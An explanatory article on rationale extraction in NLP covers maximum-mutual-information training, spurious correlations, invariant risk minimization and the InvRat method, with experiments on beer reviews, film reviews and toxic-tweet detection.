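# Invariant and causal rationale extraction against spurious correlations

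## Rationale extractors and the problem of spurious correlation

A rationale extractor is a machine-learning model that selects a small part of an input, the rationale, and then predicts the label from that part alone. The rationale is a set of words in a text, or a set of edges in a graph such as a diagram of a molecule. Researchers built these models so that people could inspect a prediction by looking at the part of the input behind it. Many also hoped that discarding most of the input would remove its misleading parts and so make the models more reliable when the data change. However, the usual training method favors whatever best predicts the label in the training data, even if it does not determine the label. The link between such a feature and the label is a spurious correlation, which can change or vanish in other data. A feature that a model relies on because of a spurious correlation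 is called a shortcut.

### Selecting, then predicting

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer. The reviewer describes each aspect of the beer in its own sentence. The smell has barnyard funk, grass and lemon peel. The sentence on the palate begins "similar to the aroma" and goes on to sourness, citrus and oak. Overall, the reviewer finds the beer crisp, with good drinkability. The reviewer gave the smell a good score, and the task is to predict that score from the text.

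Most later work builds on a design from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. It has two neural networks. The selector gives each word a probability of being kept, and a random draw from these probabilities yields a binary mask m, with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other. The predictor then receives only

Z = m ⊙ X

where X is the sequence of word vectors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so that every unselected word becomes zero. If m keeps the smell sentence, the predictor has the smell sentence and nothing else. Nobody tells the selector which words to keep, and the label is the only training signal. Since a mask of zeros and ones has no gradient to follow, Lei and colleagues sampled masks for each review and shifted the selector's probabilities towards the masks with the lowest cost. Later systems often use smoother approximations of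 the sampling, but the two networks and the product m ⊙ X are still there in *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026).

This design guarantees that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, a property that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call certification of exclusion in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Attention weights, an older kind of explanation, don't guarantee this, because a word with a low weight can still affect the output. The guarantee covers only the predictor once the mask is fixed. The selector has read the whole review, so a word it drops may have influenced which words it kept. The guarantee is also only about the model. If the predictor used the palate sentence, that sentence explains the model's answer, but not necessarily why the smell got a good score.

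### Maximum mutual information

The standard training criterion is maximum mutual information (MMI). It looks for the mask that solves

max I(Y; Z), with Z = m ⊙ X,

under limits on how long and how fragmented the selection may be. Here Y is the label, and the mutual information I(Y; Z) equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z): the uncertainty about the label before reading the rationale, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The data fix H(Y), so the best rationale is the one that makes H(Y|Z) smallest.

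For real text nobody can compute H(Y|Z) directly. Training instead minimises the cross-entropy, the average of the negative log-probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, write out why this works as a substitute:

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + KL(P(Y|Z) ‖ P̂(Y|Z))

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's estimate, P̂, is from P, the true distribution of labels given the rationale. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree. With an ideally trained predictor, the loss therefore equals H(Y|Z), and a selector that minimises it maximises I(Y; Z).

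The limits on the mask usually enter as a penalty added to the loss. In the version of Lei and colleagues, who predicted numerical ratings and so used squared error in place of cross-entropy, it is

Ω(m) = λ₁ Σ mₜ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

The first sum penalizes every selected word. The second penalizes every switch between selected and unselected text, so a continuous phrase gets a smaller penalty than the same number of scattered words. Many later papers replace the first sum with the distance between the fraction of the text selected and a target fraction.

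In practice, training can miss the optimum. One reason is what Yu and colleagues call interlocking. Suppose a text has two sentences, the first more informative, and the selector starts by choosing the second. The predictor then learns to read only the second. In their example, the loss is 2 in this state and would fall to 1 if both networks switched to the first sentence, but it rises to 10 if only the selector switches and to 20 if only the predictor does, so training can get stuck. Liu and colleagues find that once a rationale contains most of the relevant words, adding the rest hardly lowers the loss, which leaves little training signal for finding them. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) adopts two terms from earlier work: sufficiency (the rationale is enough to predict the label) and comprehensiveness (nothing relevant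 is left outside it). MMI rewards sufficiency much more than comprehensiveness. To encourage comprehensiveness, some extractors add a third network that tries to predict the label from the discarded words.

Better optimisation would help with the first of these faults but not with spurious correlation, which also affects the exact solution of the MMI problem.

### Three sentences that predict one score

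All three sentences of the gueuze review help to predict the smell score, but for different reasons. In Chang and colleagues' model, the smell sentence is a cause of the score. The overall sentence is an effect of the score, because it sums up the reviewer's impressions, including smell. The palate sentence has no direct connection with the score but correlates with it, because taste and smell are related senses and a beer that does well on one tends to do well on the other.

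Their numerical example shows that MMI can fail completely to tell these apart. Let each sentence be either positive (1) or negative (0), and let the smell sentence be positive half the time. The smell score Y agrees with the smell sentence with probability 0.9, and the overall sentence agrees with Y with probability 0.9. The palate sentence copies the other two sentences when they agree and is a coin flip when they differ, so it also agrees with Y with probability 0.9. A predictor does equally well with any one of the three, so MMI gives a selector limited to one sentence no basis for choosing the smell sentence. With slightly different probabilities, MMI could favor a wrong sentence.

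The arrow from smell sentence to smell score is an idealisation, because a reviewer forms one impression of the smell and produces both the sentence and the score from it. The arrow more accurately describes datasets where an annotator reads a text and then assigns the label. For beer reviews, the assumption that matters is the weaker one that the relation between what people write about the smell and how they score it stays the same from one group of reviews to the next.

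### Causal models and environments

A structural causal model makes such assumptions explicit. It consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, a function that generates it from its causes and random noise. In the beer model, one function generates the smell score from the smell sentence and noise. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts its links to its causes. If an editor replaces the overall sentence with "undrinkable", written do(overall = "undrinkable"), the smell score does not change, although a reader who saw that word in an unedited review would expect a lower score.

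An environment is a group of data collected under one set of conditions, such as all the reviews of one brand. Some brands are better at appearance and others at palate, so the mix of sentences differs from brand to brand. A good rationale Z should still satisfy the conditional independence Y ⊥ E | Z, which means that once Z is known, the environment E carries no further information about Y. For example, after reading the smell sentence, learning the brand does not improve one's guess at the smell score. Chang and colleagues call this property invariance.

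A second environment is enough to separate the three sentences in their example. They raise the share of positive smell sentences from 0.5 to 0.6 and leave every other rule unchanged. The table gives the probability that the score matches the sentence, first for positive sentences and then for negative ones.

| Sentence | Relation to the smell score | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
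| Smell | cause | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.900 / 0.900 |
| Overall | effect | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.926 / 0.867 |
| Palate | mere correlation | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.912 / 0.883 |

Only the smell sentence keeps its relation to the score. The other differences are small and could easily be undetectable in a modest sample. Brands that differ more would make the differences for the overall and palate sentences easier to detect.

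### Invariant risk minimization

This use of environments comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Its opening example is a classifier for pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the classifier learns to recognize the landscape instead of the animal and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable. The normal practice of pooling and shuffling the pictures destroys that information.

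Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. If Φ is the representation, w is the classifier on top of it, and Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, IRM minimizes the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the environments, subject to w minimizing Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each environment separately. A rationale fits this scheme as a representation formed only by deleting parts of the input.

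The condition is hard to impose, since checking it takes a separate minimisation for every environment. The practical version fixes w at the number 1 and penalises any sign that another value would do better:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Φ now produces the prediction itself. The gradient measures how fast the loss in environment e would change as that prediction is scaled up or down. If the gradient is zero in every environment, none needs its own correction. The constant λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

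Arjovsky and colleagues give a three-variable model in which one can follow the mechanism by hand. Call the cause C, the label Y and the effect F, and let N(0, v) stand for random noise with mean 0 and variance v:

C ← N(0, σ²), Y ← C + N(0, σ²), F ← Y + N(0, 1)

Let σ² be 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. In both environments, the best linear prediction of Y from C alone is C itself. The best prediction from F alone multiplies F by σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. With both variables available, ordinary training puts nearly all the weight on F (0.909 and 0.952), because F predicts Y with less noise than C does. If an intervention then sets F to a million, the predictions become badly wrong because Y does not change. The IRM penalty detects this reliance on F. For the prediction C, the gradient is zero in both environments, since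 the noise in Y is unrelated to C. For a prediction c·F, the gradient is zero in a given environment only when c equals the best multiplier there or when c is 0, which means ignoring F. Since the two multipliers differ, only c = 0 gives a zero gradient in both environments.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to text. The proof that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments covers only linear models, and it requires enough environments that differ enough from one another. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to find a corresponding condition for nonlinear models and could not. They also warn that two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them provides no information, and that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the invariance being sought.

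### The BeerAdvocate reviews

Much of the evidence on rationale extractors comes from one collection of beer reviews, which McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, gathered from the website BeerAdvocate. It holds 1,586,259 reviews by 33,387 users, each with free text and ratings for look, smell, taste, feel (the palate) and overall impression. In about 1,000 reviews, each sentence is also labelled with the aspect it discusses. McAuley and colleagues first paid crowdworkers for labels, but these matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases. They then hired two people who could answer questions about beer, and these two agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). The expert labels serve as gold rationales, so a selector trained on the smell score should pick words from the smell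 sentences.

The average correlation between two of the ratings is about 0.64, and Lei and colleagues found a maximum of 0.79, between taste and overall. They expected correlations this strong to confuse a model, so they selected a less correlated subset of reviews before training. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression to predict its rating from the other four and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors, such as a review of a beer that smells wonderful but is otherwise poor. They stopped adding reviews when the correlation in the selected set began to rise steeply, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste as a target because its correlation with the overall score was above 0.5 even after this selection.

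On these decorrelated subsets, 96.3% of the words that the best version of the extractor selected for appearance were in sentences about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%. These are good results for a model trained without gold rationales, but the researchers had already weakened the shortcut in the data by hand, so they provide little evidence about whether MMI can avoid one. Doing this also required ratings of the other aspects, which a dataset with a single label per text does not have. Chang and colleagues instead trained on the most correlated reviews, which is a much harder test.

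### Faithfulness, plausibility and robustness

A high share of words from the right sentences is evidence of plausibility, which is how closely a rationale agrees with the gold rationale. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They say human judgements of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure faithfulness, since people who could recognise the model's real reasoning would not need the explanation.

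A shortcut rationale can be perfectly faithful. If the predictor scores smell using the sentence about palate, and the rationale is that sentence, then the rationale correctly identifies the basis for the score, even though that basis is a bad one.

Selecting first does not guarantee faithfulness either. Researchers generally accept a rationale as faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input, but *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects that the selector may encode the label in the pattern of the mask, for instance by selecting early words for one class and late words for the other. In its test on film reviews, a classifier trained only on the masks from Lei and colleagues' extractor, without any words, reached 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that the masks carried information about the label, but does not prove that the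 predictor used it. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, respond with a single model that classifies the full text and, in the same pass, scores how much each word matters to the classification. It learns both tasks together, but it learns to classify only from unmasked text. The selection therefore cannot dictate the answer, but because the classifier receives every word, there is no longer a guarantee that it ignored the unselected ones.

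Predictions are robust if they stay correct when the data change. The strength of a correlation may differ between training and test data, as between two brands of beer. Test data with a different distribution from the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Someone may also add text to the input. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) appended "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review. A model that used the whole text changed its answer, while a rationale extractor left out "horrible" and kept the correct answer. Across their tests, extraction gave only partial protection, and plausible rationales did not guarantee it. Extractors trained to match human rationales lost more accuracy under such additions than extractors trained on the labels alone.

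## Invariant rationalization: the beer and film review experiments

Chang and colleagues turned the invariance condition into InvRat, a training method for rationale extractors. Like MMI, it rewards the selector for choosing text that predicts the label well. It also penalizes the selector whenever knowing the environment would improve a prediction made from the rationale alone. InvRat measures that improvement during training by using a second predictor that receives the environment label.

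### Why a second environment separates the sentences

Write X₁ for the smell sentence, X₂ for the overall sentence and X₃ for the palate sentence, each 1 if positive and 0 if negative. In the beer example, all three match the smell score Y equally often in the first environment, and only X₁ keeps its relation to Y in the second. The reason is that raising the share of positive smell sentences from 0.5 to 0.6 makes good scores more common:

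P(Y = 1) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The overall sentence still matches the score with probability 0.9, whatever the score is. Bayes' rule then gives

P(Y = 1 | X₂ = 1) = (0.58 × 0.9) / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1) = 0.522 / 0.564 ≈ 0.926

A guess at the score from the overall sentence depends on how common good scores are, because that sentence is an effect of the score. The smell sentence is a cause of the score, so the probability when guessing from it stays at 0.9.

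The palate sentence takes one more step. If the smell sentence is positive and the score is good, the overall sentence is positive with probability 0.9, and the palate sentence then copies the two. Otherwise they differ and it is a coin flip, so it is positive with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95. The same reasoning for the other three combinations of smell sentence and score gives

P(Y = 1, X₃ = 1) = 0.54 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.45 = 0.531
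P(Y = 0, X₃ = 1) = 0.06 × 0.55 + 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.051

and therefore P(Y = 1 | X₃ = 1) = 0.531 / 0.582 ≈ 0.912.

### The constraint and the game

InvRat looks for the mask that solves

max I(Y; Z), with Z = m ⊙ X and Y ⊥ E | Z,

under the usual limits on length and fragmentation. The independence condition is the only addition to MMI. It is hard to impose directly, so Chang and colleagues restate it in terms of entropy:

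Y ⊥ E | Z exactly when H(Y|Z, E) = H(Y|Z)

Extra information never increases the entropy, so H(Y|Z, E) is at most H(Y|Z), and the method only has to reduce the difference between them to zero.

Two predictors estimate the two entropies. The environment-agnostic predictor fᵢ receives only the rationale. The environment-aware predictor fₑ receives the rationale and the environment label. With ℓ for the cross-entropy on one example and 𝔼 for the average over the data, their losses after training are

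Lᵢ* = min over fᵢ of 𝔼[ℓ(Y; fᵢ(Z))]
Lₑ* = min over fₑ of 𝔼[ℓ(Y; fₑ(Z, E))]

and the selector g minimizes

Lᵢ* + λ h(Lᵢ* − Lₑ*)

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty and h is an increasing convex function. Chang and colleagues suggest h(t) = t, or h(t) = max(t, 0), which ignores negative gaps. A negative gap can only come from imperfect training, because an ideal environment-aware predictor could ignore the environment label and do as well as the predictor that doesn't see it. If both predictors are flexible enough and fully trained, Lᵢ* equals H(Y|Z) and Lₑ* equals H(Y|Z, E). The gap then equals the information the environment carries about the label once the rationale is known.

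Written as one problem, this is a game with three players:

min over g, fᵢ, max over fₑ of Lᵢ(g, fᵢ) + λ h(Lᵢ(g, fᵢ) − Lₑ(g, fₑ))

The environment-aware predictor's loss enters the objective with a minus sign, so this predictor maximizes the objective by predicting as well as it can. The selector cooperates with the environment-agnostic predictor and competes with the environment-aware one, so it must select text for which the environment label does not improve prediction. Training alternates between gradient steps for the selector and the two predictors. The environment-aware predictor is used only during training, so the finished model needs no environment labels for new texts.

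This differs from the practical penalty of invariant risk minimization, which only measures whether scaling the prediction up or down would help in some environment. An environment-aware predictor can learn any correction, but this requires training another network and stabilizing an adversarial game.

The beer example shows how the penalty changes the selector's choice. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of reviews from the two environments. The table below gives the two predictors' ideal losses for each one-sentence rationale, using natural logarithms.

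| Rationale | Environment-agnostic loss | Environment-aware loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell (X₁) | 0.32508 | 0.32508 | 0 |
| Overall (X₂) | 0.32393 | 0.32276 | 0.0012 |
| Palate (X₃) | 0.32479 | 0.32450 | 0.0003 |

On the pooled data, MMI no longer rates the sentences equally. It ranks the overall sentence first, since that sentence has the lowest loss in the first column, and the smell sentence last. With h(t) = t, the order reverses once λ reaches about 1, putting the smell sentence first. But the margins are tiny. An error of one thousandth in either predictor's loss would hide the signal, so in practice the method needs environments that differ much more than these.

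The example also depends on limiting the rationale to one sentence. If the selector may take two, choosing the smell and overall sentences lowers the loss to 0.179, and the gap is still zero because the second environment changed only how often smell sentences are positive, which doesn't matter once the smell sentence is known. To exclude the overall sentence from a longer rationale, the environments must also differ in how reviewers sum up a beer they have scored. Chang and colleagues' general model allows for such differences, and they note that changes in the other sentences would make X₂ and X₃ easier to expose.

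### Why the environment labels are needed

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that a method cannot discover the unstable features from pooled data without further assumptions. They study invariant learning in general, without rationales, but their penalty is nearly the same as InvRat's. For each environment, it is the loss of the shared predictor minus the loss of a predictor trained for that environment alone.

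Their counterexample has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, unrelated to the sentences above. In one world, the label Y copies X₁ with probability 0.75, and X₂ then copies Y with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. X₁ is the invariant feature and X₂ the shortcut. In the second world, Y copies X₂ with probability 0.85, and X₁ then copies Y with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, so the roles are reversed. Pooling the environments in equal parts gives identical data in the two worlds. For instance, X₁, X₂ and Y all agree with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 in both. An algorithm given only the pooled data therefore cannot identify the invariant feature correctly in both worlds, however many examples it has.

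Lin and colleagues then built both cases from images of colored handwritten digits, with shape as the invariant feature in one dataset and color in the other. A method that infers the environments from the behavior of an ordinarily trained model reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was invariant and 17.8% when color was. Invariant risk minimization, given the true environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. The environment labels therefore supply information that the inputs and target labels lack, and InvRat's advantage over an MMI extractor partly reflects this information.

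### What the theorem guarantees

Chang and colleagues also prove a result about new environments. It assumes the causal graph of the beer example, in which the environment affects the sentences but never directly affects the score. It also assumes enough training data, training that reaches the best possible solution, and a predictor that receives no environment label and is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities.

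An adversary then designs the test environment by choosing how often smell sentences are positive, how the overall sentence depends on the smell sentence and the score, and how the palate sentence depends on the other two. The adversary cannot alter P(Y|X₁), the way the score depends on the smell sentence. By Theorem 1, X₁ alone has the lowest worst-case loss over these environments among all subsets of the three sentences.

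The proof compares X₁ with an arbitrary subset Z:

1. Let the adversary make the overall and palate sentences pure noise, unrelated to anything else. Only the smell sentence, if Z includes it, now says anything about the score.
2. The predictor still uses the probabilities it learned from Z in training. Its loss is a cross-entropy, which is never below the entropy of Y given whatever useful part of Z remains.
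3. That entropy is never below H(Y|X₁), because the useful part of Z is either X₁ or nothing.
4. A predictor that uses X₁ alone has a loss of exactly H(Y|X₁), because P(Y|X₁) is the same as in training.
5. The adversary may have even worse options against Z, but nothing done to the other two sentences can affect a predictor that never sees them. The worst case for X₁ is therefore no worse than the worst case for Z.

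In the first environment of the beer example, a predictor trained on the overall sentence learns to give probability 0.9 to the matching score. If the overall sentence is random at test time and matches the score half the time, the predictor's average loss is ½(−ln 0.9) + ½(−ln 0.1) ≈ 1.20. If the adversary makes the sentence always contradict the score, the loss is 2.30. The predictor that uses the smell sentence has a loss of 0.325 in either case.

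But a worst-case guarantee can be a poor guide to ordinary cases. If the overall sentence always matched the score at test time, the predictor that uses it would have a loss of only 0.105, lower than the invariant predictor's. Dropping a shortcut lowers accuracy as long as the shortcut keeps working. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the three-player game finds the rationale X₁. And it treats a rationale as one fixed choice among three sentences for all reviews, whereas a real selector picks different words in each review and must learn which ones are about smell.

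### Film reviews with an added punctuation mark

The first experiment adds a shortcut whose strength the experimenters control. Chang and colleagues used the IMDB dataset, which has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. They added a punctuation mark to the start of every review. Positive reviews get a comma and negative reviews a full stop with probability α, and otherwise the marks are swapped. The mark is an effect of the label, like the overall sentence in the beer example, and does not express the reviewer's opinion of the film.

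They split the training reviews at random into two environments and set α to 0.9 in one and 0.7 in the other. They also split the original test set into a validation half and a final test half. In the validation half, α is 0.5, which makes the mark uninformative. In the final test half, α is 0.1 and 0.3, so the mark usually points to the wrong label. A model that read only the mark would be right for 80% of the training reviews and 20% of the final test reviews.

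Both extractors feed pretrained word vectors into gated recurrent units, a kind of neural network that reads a text word by word, here in both directions. The comparison model is the standard extractor of Lei and colleagues, trained with MMI. The published version of the paper adds a model that reads the full text without selecting any of it.

| Model | Test reviews with the mark in the rationale (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) |
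|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (full text) | 100.00 | 78.00 | 82.90 |
| Standard extractor (MMI) | 78.24 | 72.25 | 78.90 |
| InvRat | 0.00 | 87.05 | 86.65 |

InvRat never selected the mark, and its accuracy did not fall when the mark became misleading. The standard extractor selected it in more than three quarters of the reviews and scored almost 15 points lower on the test.

The standard extractor did nearly 6 points worse than the model given the full review. Selection by itself made the predictions less robust here, probably because the mark has more influence when the input contains few other words than when it contains the whole review.

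Chang and colleagues left out extractors with a third network that reads the discarded words. To make the rationale comprehensive, the selector in such an extractor has to keep that network from predicting the label. In this dataset, the selector must therefore include the mark in the rationale, even though the mark is a shortcut.

Several features of the test favor InvRat. The two environments are random halves of one dataset, so apart from chance they differ only in the strength of the shortcut. That difference is also large. When the rationale is the mark alone, the ideal gap between the two predictors is 0.032, nearly 30 times the gap for the overall sentence in the beer example. The experimenters also chose λ and the other settings by accuracy on validation reviews in which the mark was useless. They tuned the standard extractor the same way, so the comparison is fair, but someone who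 does not know the shortcut cannot prepare such a validation set.

The experiment also lacks a full-text model trained with an invariance penalty, so it cannot show how much of InvRat's advantage comes from selecting words. More recent work suggests that the penalty can help a lot without word selection. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used a very similar design with classifiers that read the whole text. In one condition, they inserted words that matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none in the test set. In two other conditions, the shortcut came from a hidden common cause or from a biased choice of examples. They applied all three conditions to book reviews, news articles and film plots, training only a linear classifier on fixed text representations from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language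 model.

When the shortcut was reversed, invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the training data, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points because it gave up a shortcut that still worked there. These classifiers had no selector. InvRat adds one that passes only the rationale to the predictor, so a reader who sees that the mark is absent from the rationale knows that the predictor did not use it.

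### Beer reviews with correlated ratings

The second experiment uses shortcuts that occur naturally in the data. Chang and colleagues trained separate models on BeerAdvocate reviews to predict whether a beer's appearance, aroma or palate got a good or bad rating. For training, they used the reviews in which the ratings of different aspects agree most.

"Invariant Rationalization" suggests beer brands as natural environments but does not use them here. Instead, it builds environments for each aspect by fitting a linear regression that predicts the aspect's rating from the ratings of the other aspects, excluding the overall rating. A small error means the rating follows its usual correlation with the others in that review. The quarter of reviews with the smallest errors supplies the first training environment, and the next quarter supplies the second. Validation reviews come from the half with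 the largest errors, where the correlations are weakest. Each training environment has 5,000 reviews and the validation set has 2,000, with equal numbers of good and bad ratings.

This construction fits the theory less well than the punctuation marks do. The regression error depends on the rating that the model has to predict, so the division into environments uses the label, whereas in the causal graph the environment influences only the sentences. The experiment therefore assumes, without checking, that the rating still depends on the relevant sentence in the same way in both groups.

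All the models in this experiment select one continuous passage of 10, 20 or 30 words, because the comparison models did much worse when the selectors could choose scattered words. The selector scores every position in the review, and the passage starts at the highest-scoring position. Picking a maximum has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute to compute the updates. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the starting position, and adding the probabilities of all the starting positions that would include a word gives the probability that the word is in the passage.

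The sentence labels on about 1,000 reviews again serve as gold rationales. Precision is the share of selected words that lie in gold sentences, and recall is the share of words in gold sentences that the model selected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, shown in percent. The three-player extractor has a third network that reads the discarded words.

| Aspect | Words selected | Standard extractor | Three-player extractor | InvRat |
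|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10 | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Appearance | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Appearance | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Aroma | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Aroma | 30 | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
| Palate | 10 | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
| Palate | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
| Palate | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

InvRat has the highest F1 in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is aroma with 10 words, where it is nearly level with the three-player extractor (32.36 against 32.57). Scores for different lengths are not directly comparable, because a 10-word passage cannot get high recall even if every word is right. The precision and recall figures imply that the gold sentences contain about 24 words on appearance, 20 on aroma and 17 on palate, so a perfect 10-word passage on appearance would have an F1 of about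 59.

The gains are largest for appearance. With 20-word rationales, 58.0% of the words InvRat selected were in sentences about appearance, against 13.5% for the standard extractor. Lei and colleagues had reached 96.3% on their decorrelated reviews with the same basic design as the standard extractor. They let the extractor choose words freely and trained on many more reviews, so 96.3% and 13.5% are not strictly comparable, but the large drop suggests that the earlier result depended heavily on the choice of training data.

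For palate, InvRat's results look less stable. Going from 20 to 30 words lowers its precision from 44.0% to 26.5%, which is understandable when the gold sentences are short, but recall also falls, from 52.8% to 46.9%. If the longer passage had extended the shorter one, recall could not have fallen, so the model trained with 30 words must often have chosen a different part of the review. Chang and colleagues say they used several random starting points to avoid poor solutions, but they give one result per setting and don't report how much results vary between runs.

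The accuracy figures are much less impressive than the F1 scores. Correlations are weaker in the validation reviews than in the training reviews, so accuracy on the validation reviews tests robustness, though only mildly, because the experimenters also used them to choose the settings. InvRat was more accurate than the standard extractor in all nine comparisons, by 0.45 to 3.6 percentage points, but the three-player extractor beat InvRat in six and tied in one. For appearance with 20 words, the three-player extractor reached 82.56% accuracy although only 15.6% of its selected words were about appearance. InvRat reached 81.30% accuracy, and 58.0% of its selected words were about appearance.

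At least two things could explain why a model can predict appearance so well from the wrong sentences. Half of the reviews count as weakly correlated here, and the other aspects may still predict appearance quite well in that half. Or the selector may pass information to the predictor through its choice of passage, picking one kind of phrase for good beers and another for bad ones. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, it is good evidence that the invariance penalty makes rationales more plausible, but only weak evidence that it makes predictions more robust.

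### The human study and later repetitions

Chang and colleagues also showed rationales to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They set aside 400 reviews for each aspect from the weakly correlated half. A worker saw only the selected words from one review and had to guess whether they were about appearance, aroma or palate. Workers guessed correctly most often with InvRat's rationales, for every aspect and rationale length.

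In one review of a coffee stout, for example, InvRat's palate rationale starts with "mouth is pretty solid, a bit light", which leaves little doubt about the topic. But the task only requires recognizing the topic. Many reviewers name each aspect, so a passage containing the word "aroma" could get full marks even if it gave no evidence of whether the aroma was good. Like the F1 scores, the study measures plausibility.

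An independent repetition a year later gave more mixed results. In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) trained InvRat and the standard extractor on 50,000 beer reviews that they had not decorrelated, using recurrent networks of the same size and including taste and the overall rating as targets. With 20 words, InvRat's F1 averaged 34.8 over the five aspects, against 24.9 for the standard extractor, and was higher on every aspect. With 10 words, InvRat averaged 25.5 against 23.2, but the standard extractor was better on aroma (24.0 against 20.8) and palate (20.6 against 12.1).

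Antognini and Faltings compared both with their own model, which selects several passages at once, one for each topic it discovers, and discourages overlap between them. It was trained only on the overall rating, without environments, yet it averaged 44.9 with 20 words and 28.0 with 10. The comparison with InvRat is not quite even, because their model also had help from a second model trained on the full text. Still, a selector can evidently avoid confusing the aspects of a beer without using invariance.

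All of these extractors are recurrent networks with fixed or pretrained word vectors, an older technology by 2020. The perfect result on film reviews did not carry over to beer reviews with BERT, a larger pretrained language model. In *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023), a BERT version of InvRat still selected 40.3% of the injected punctuation marks when the target was aroma and 7.2% when it was palate.

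## Choosing environments: toxic-language detection and the limits of invariance

InvRat can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut's link to the label differs between environments, so its results depend on how researchers divide the data. In the film-review experiment, the researchers created that difference themselves. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) had to find a suitable division for real tweets in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*. Toxicity detectors often flag harmless tweets that mention a minority or contain African American English (AAE), because both features act as shortcuts for the label "toxic". Platforms that use such detectors may then remove harmless posts by the people they mean to protect.

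### Dividing tweets by vocabulary and by dialect

The dataset has about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. It came without labels for identity words or dialect, so Chuang and colleagues inferred them automatically. They used a handmade word list to divide the tweets into four lexical environments: tweets with neutral words for minorities (such as "gay" or "Muslim"), tweets with offensive words for minorities, tweets with other swear words, and the rest. They also used a statistical model of word use to divide the tweets into four dialect environments: AAE, white-aligned English, Hispanic and other. They trained one version of InvRat on each set of environments.

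The selector and the two predictors are each a copy of RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model. The selector is trained to keep a fifth of the words. Training took about nine hours, compared with two for an ordinary classifier. The table gives the F1 score for detecting toxic tweets, then the false-positive rate for each group, which is the percentage of non-toxic tweets that the model labels toxic. All figures are averages over three runs.

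| Model | F1, all tweets | Neutral identity words | Offensive identity words | Swear words | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
| Full text, listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| InvRat, lexical environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| InvRat, dialect environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

Both versions more than halve the false positives for neutral identity words and lose little F1 overall. The choice of environments matters most for AAE, where the lexical division raises the false-positive rate and the dialect division lowers it. Deleting the listed words more than doubles the false-positive rate for neutral identity words. Chuang and colleagues suspect that no list can cover every word that carries the bias.

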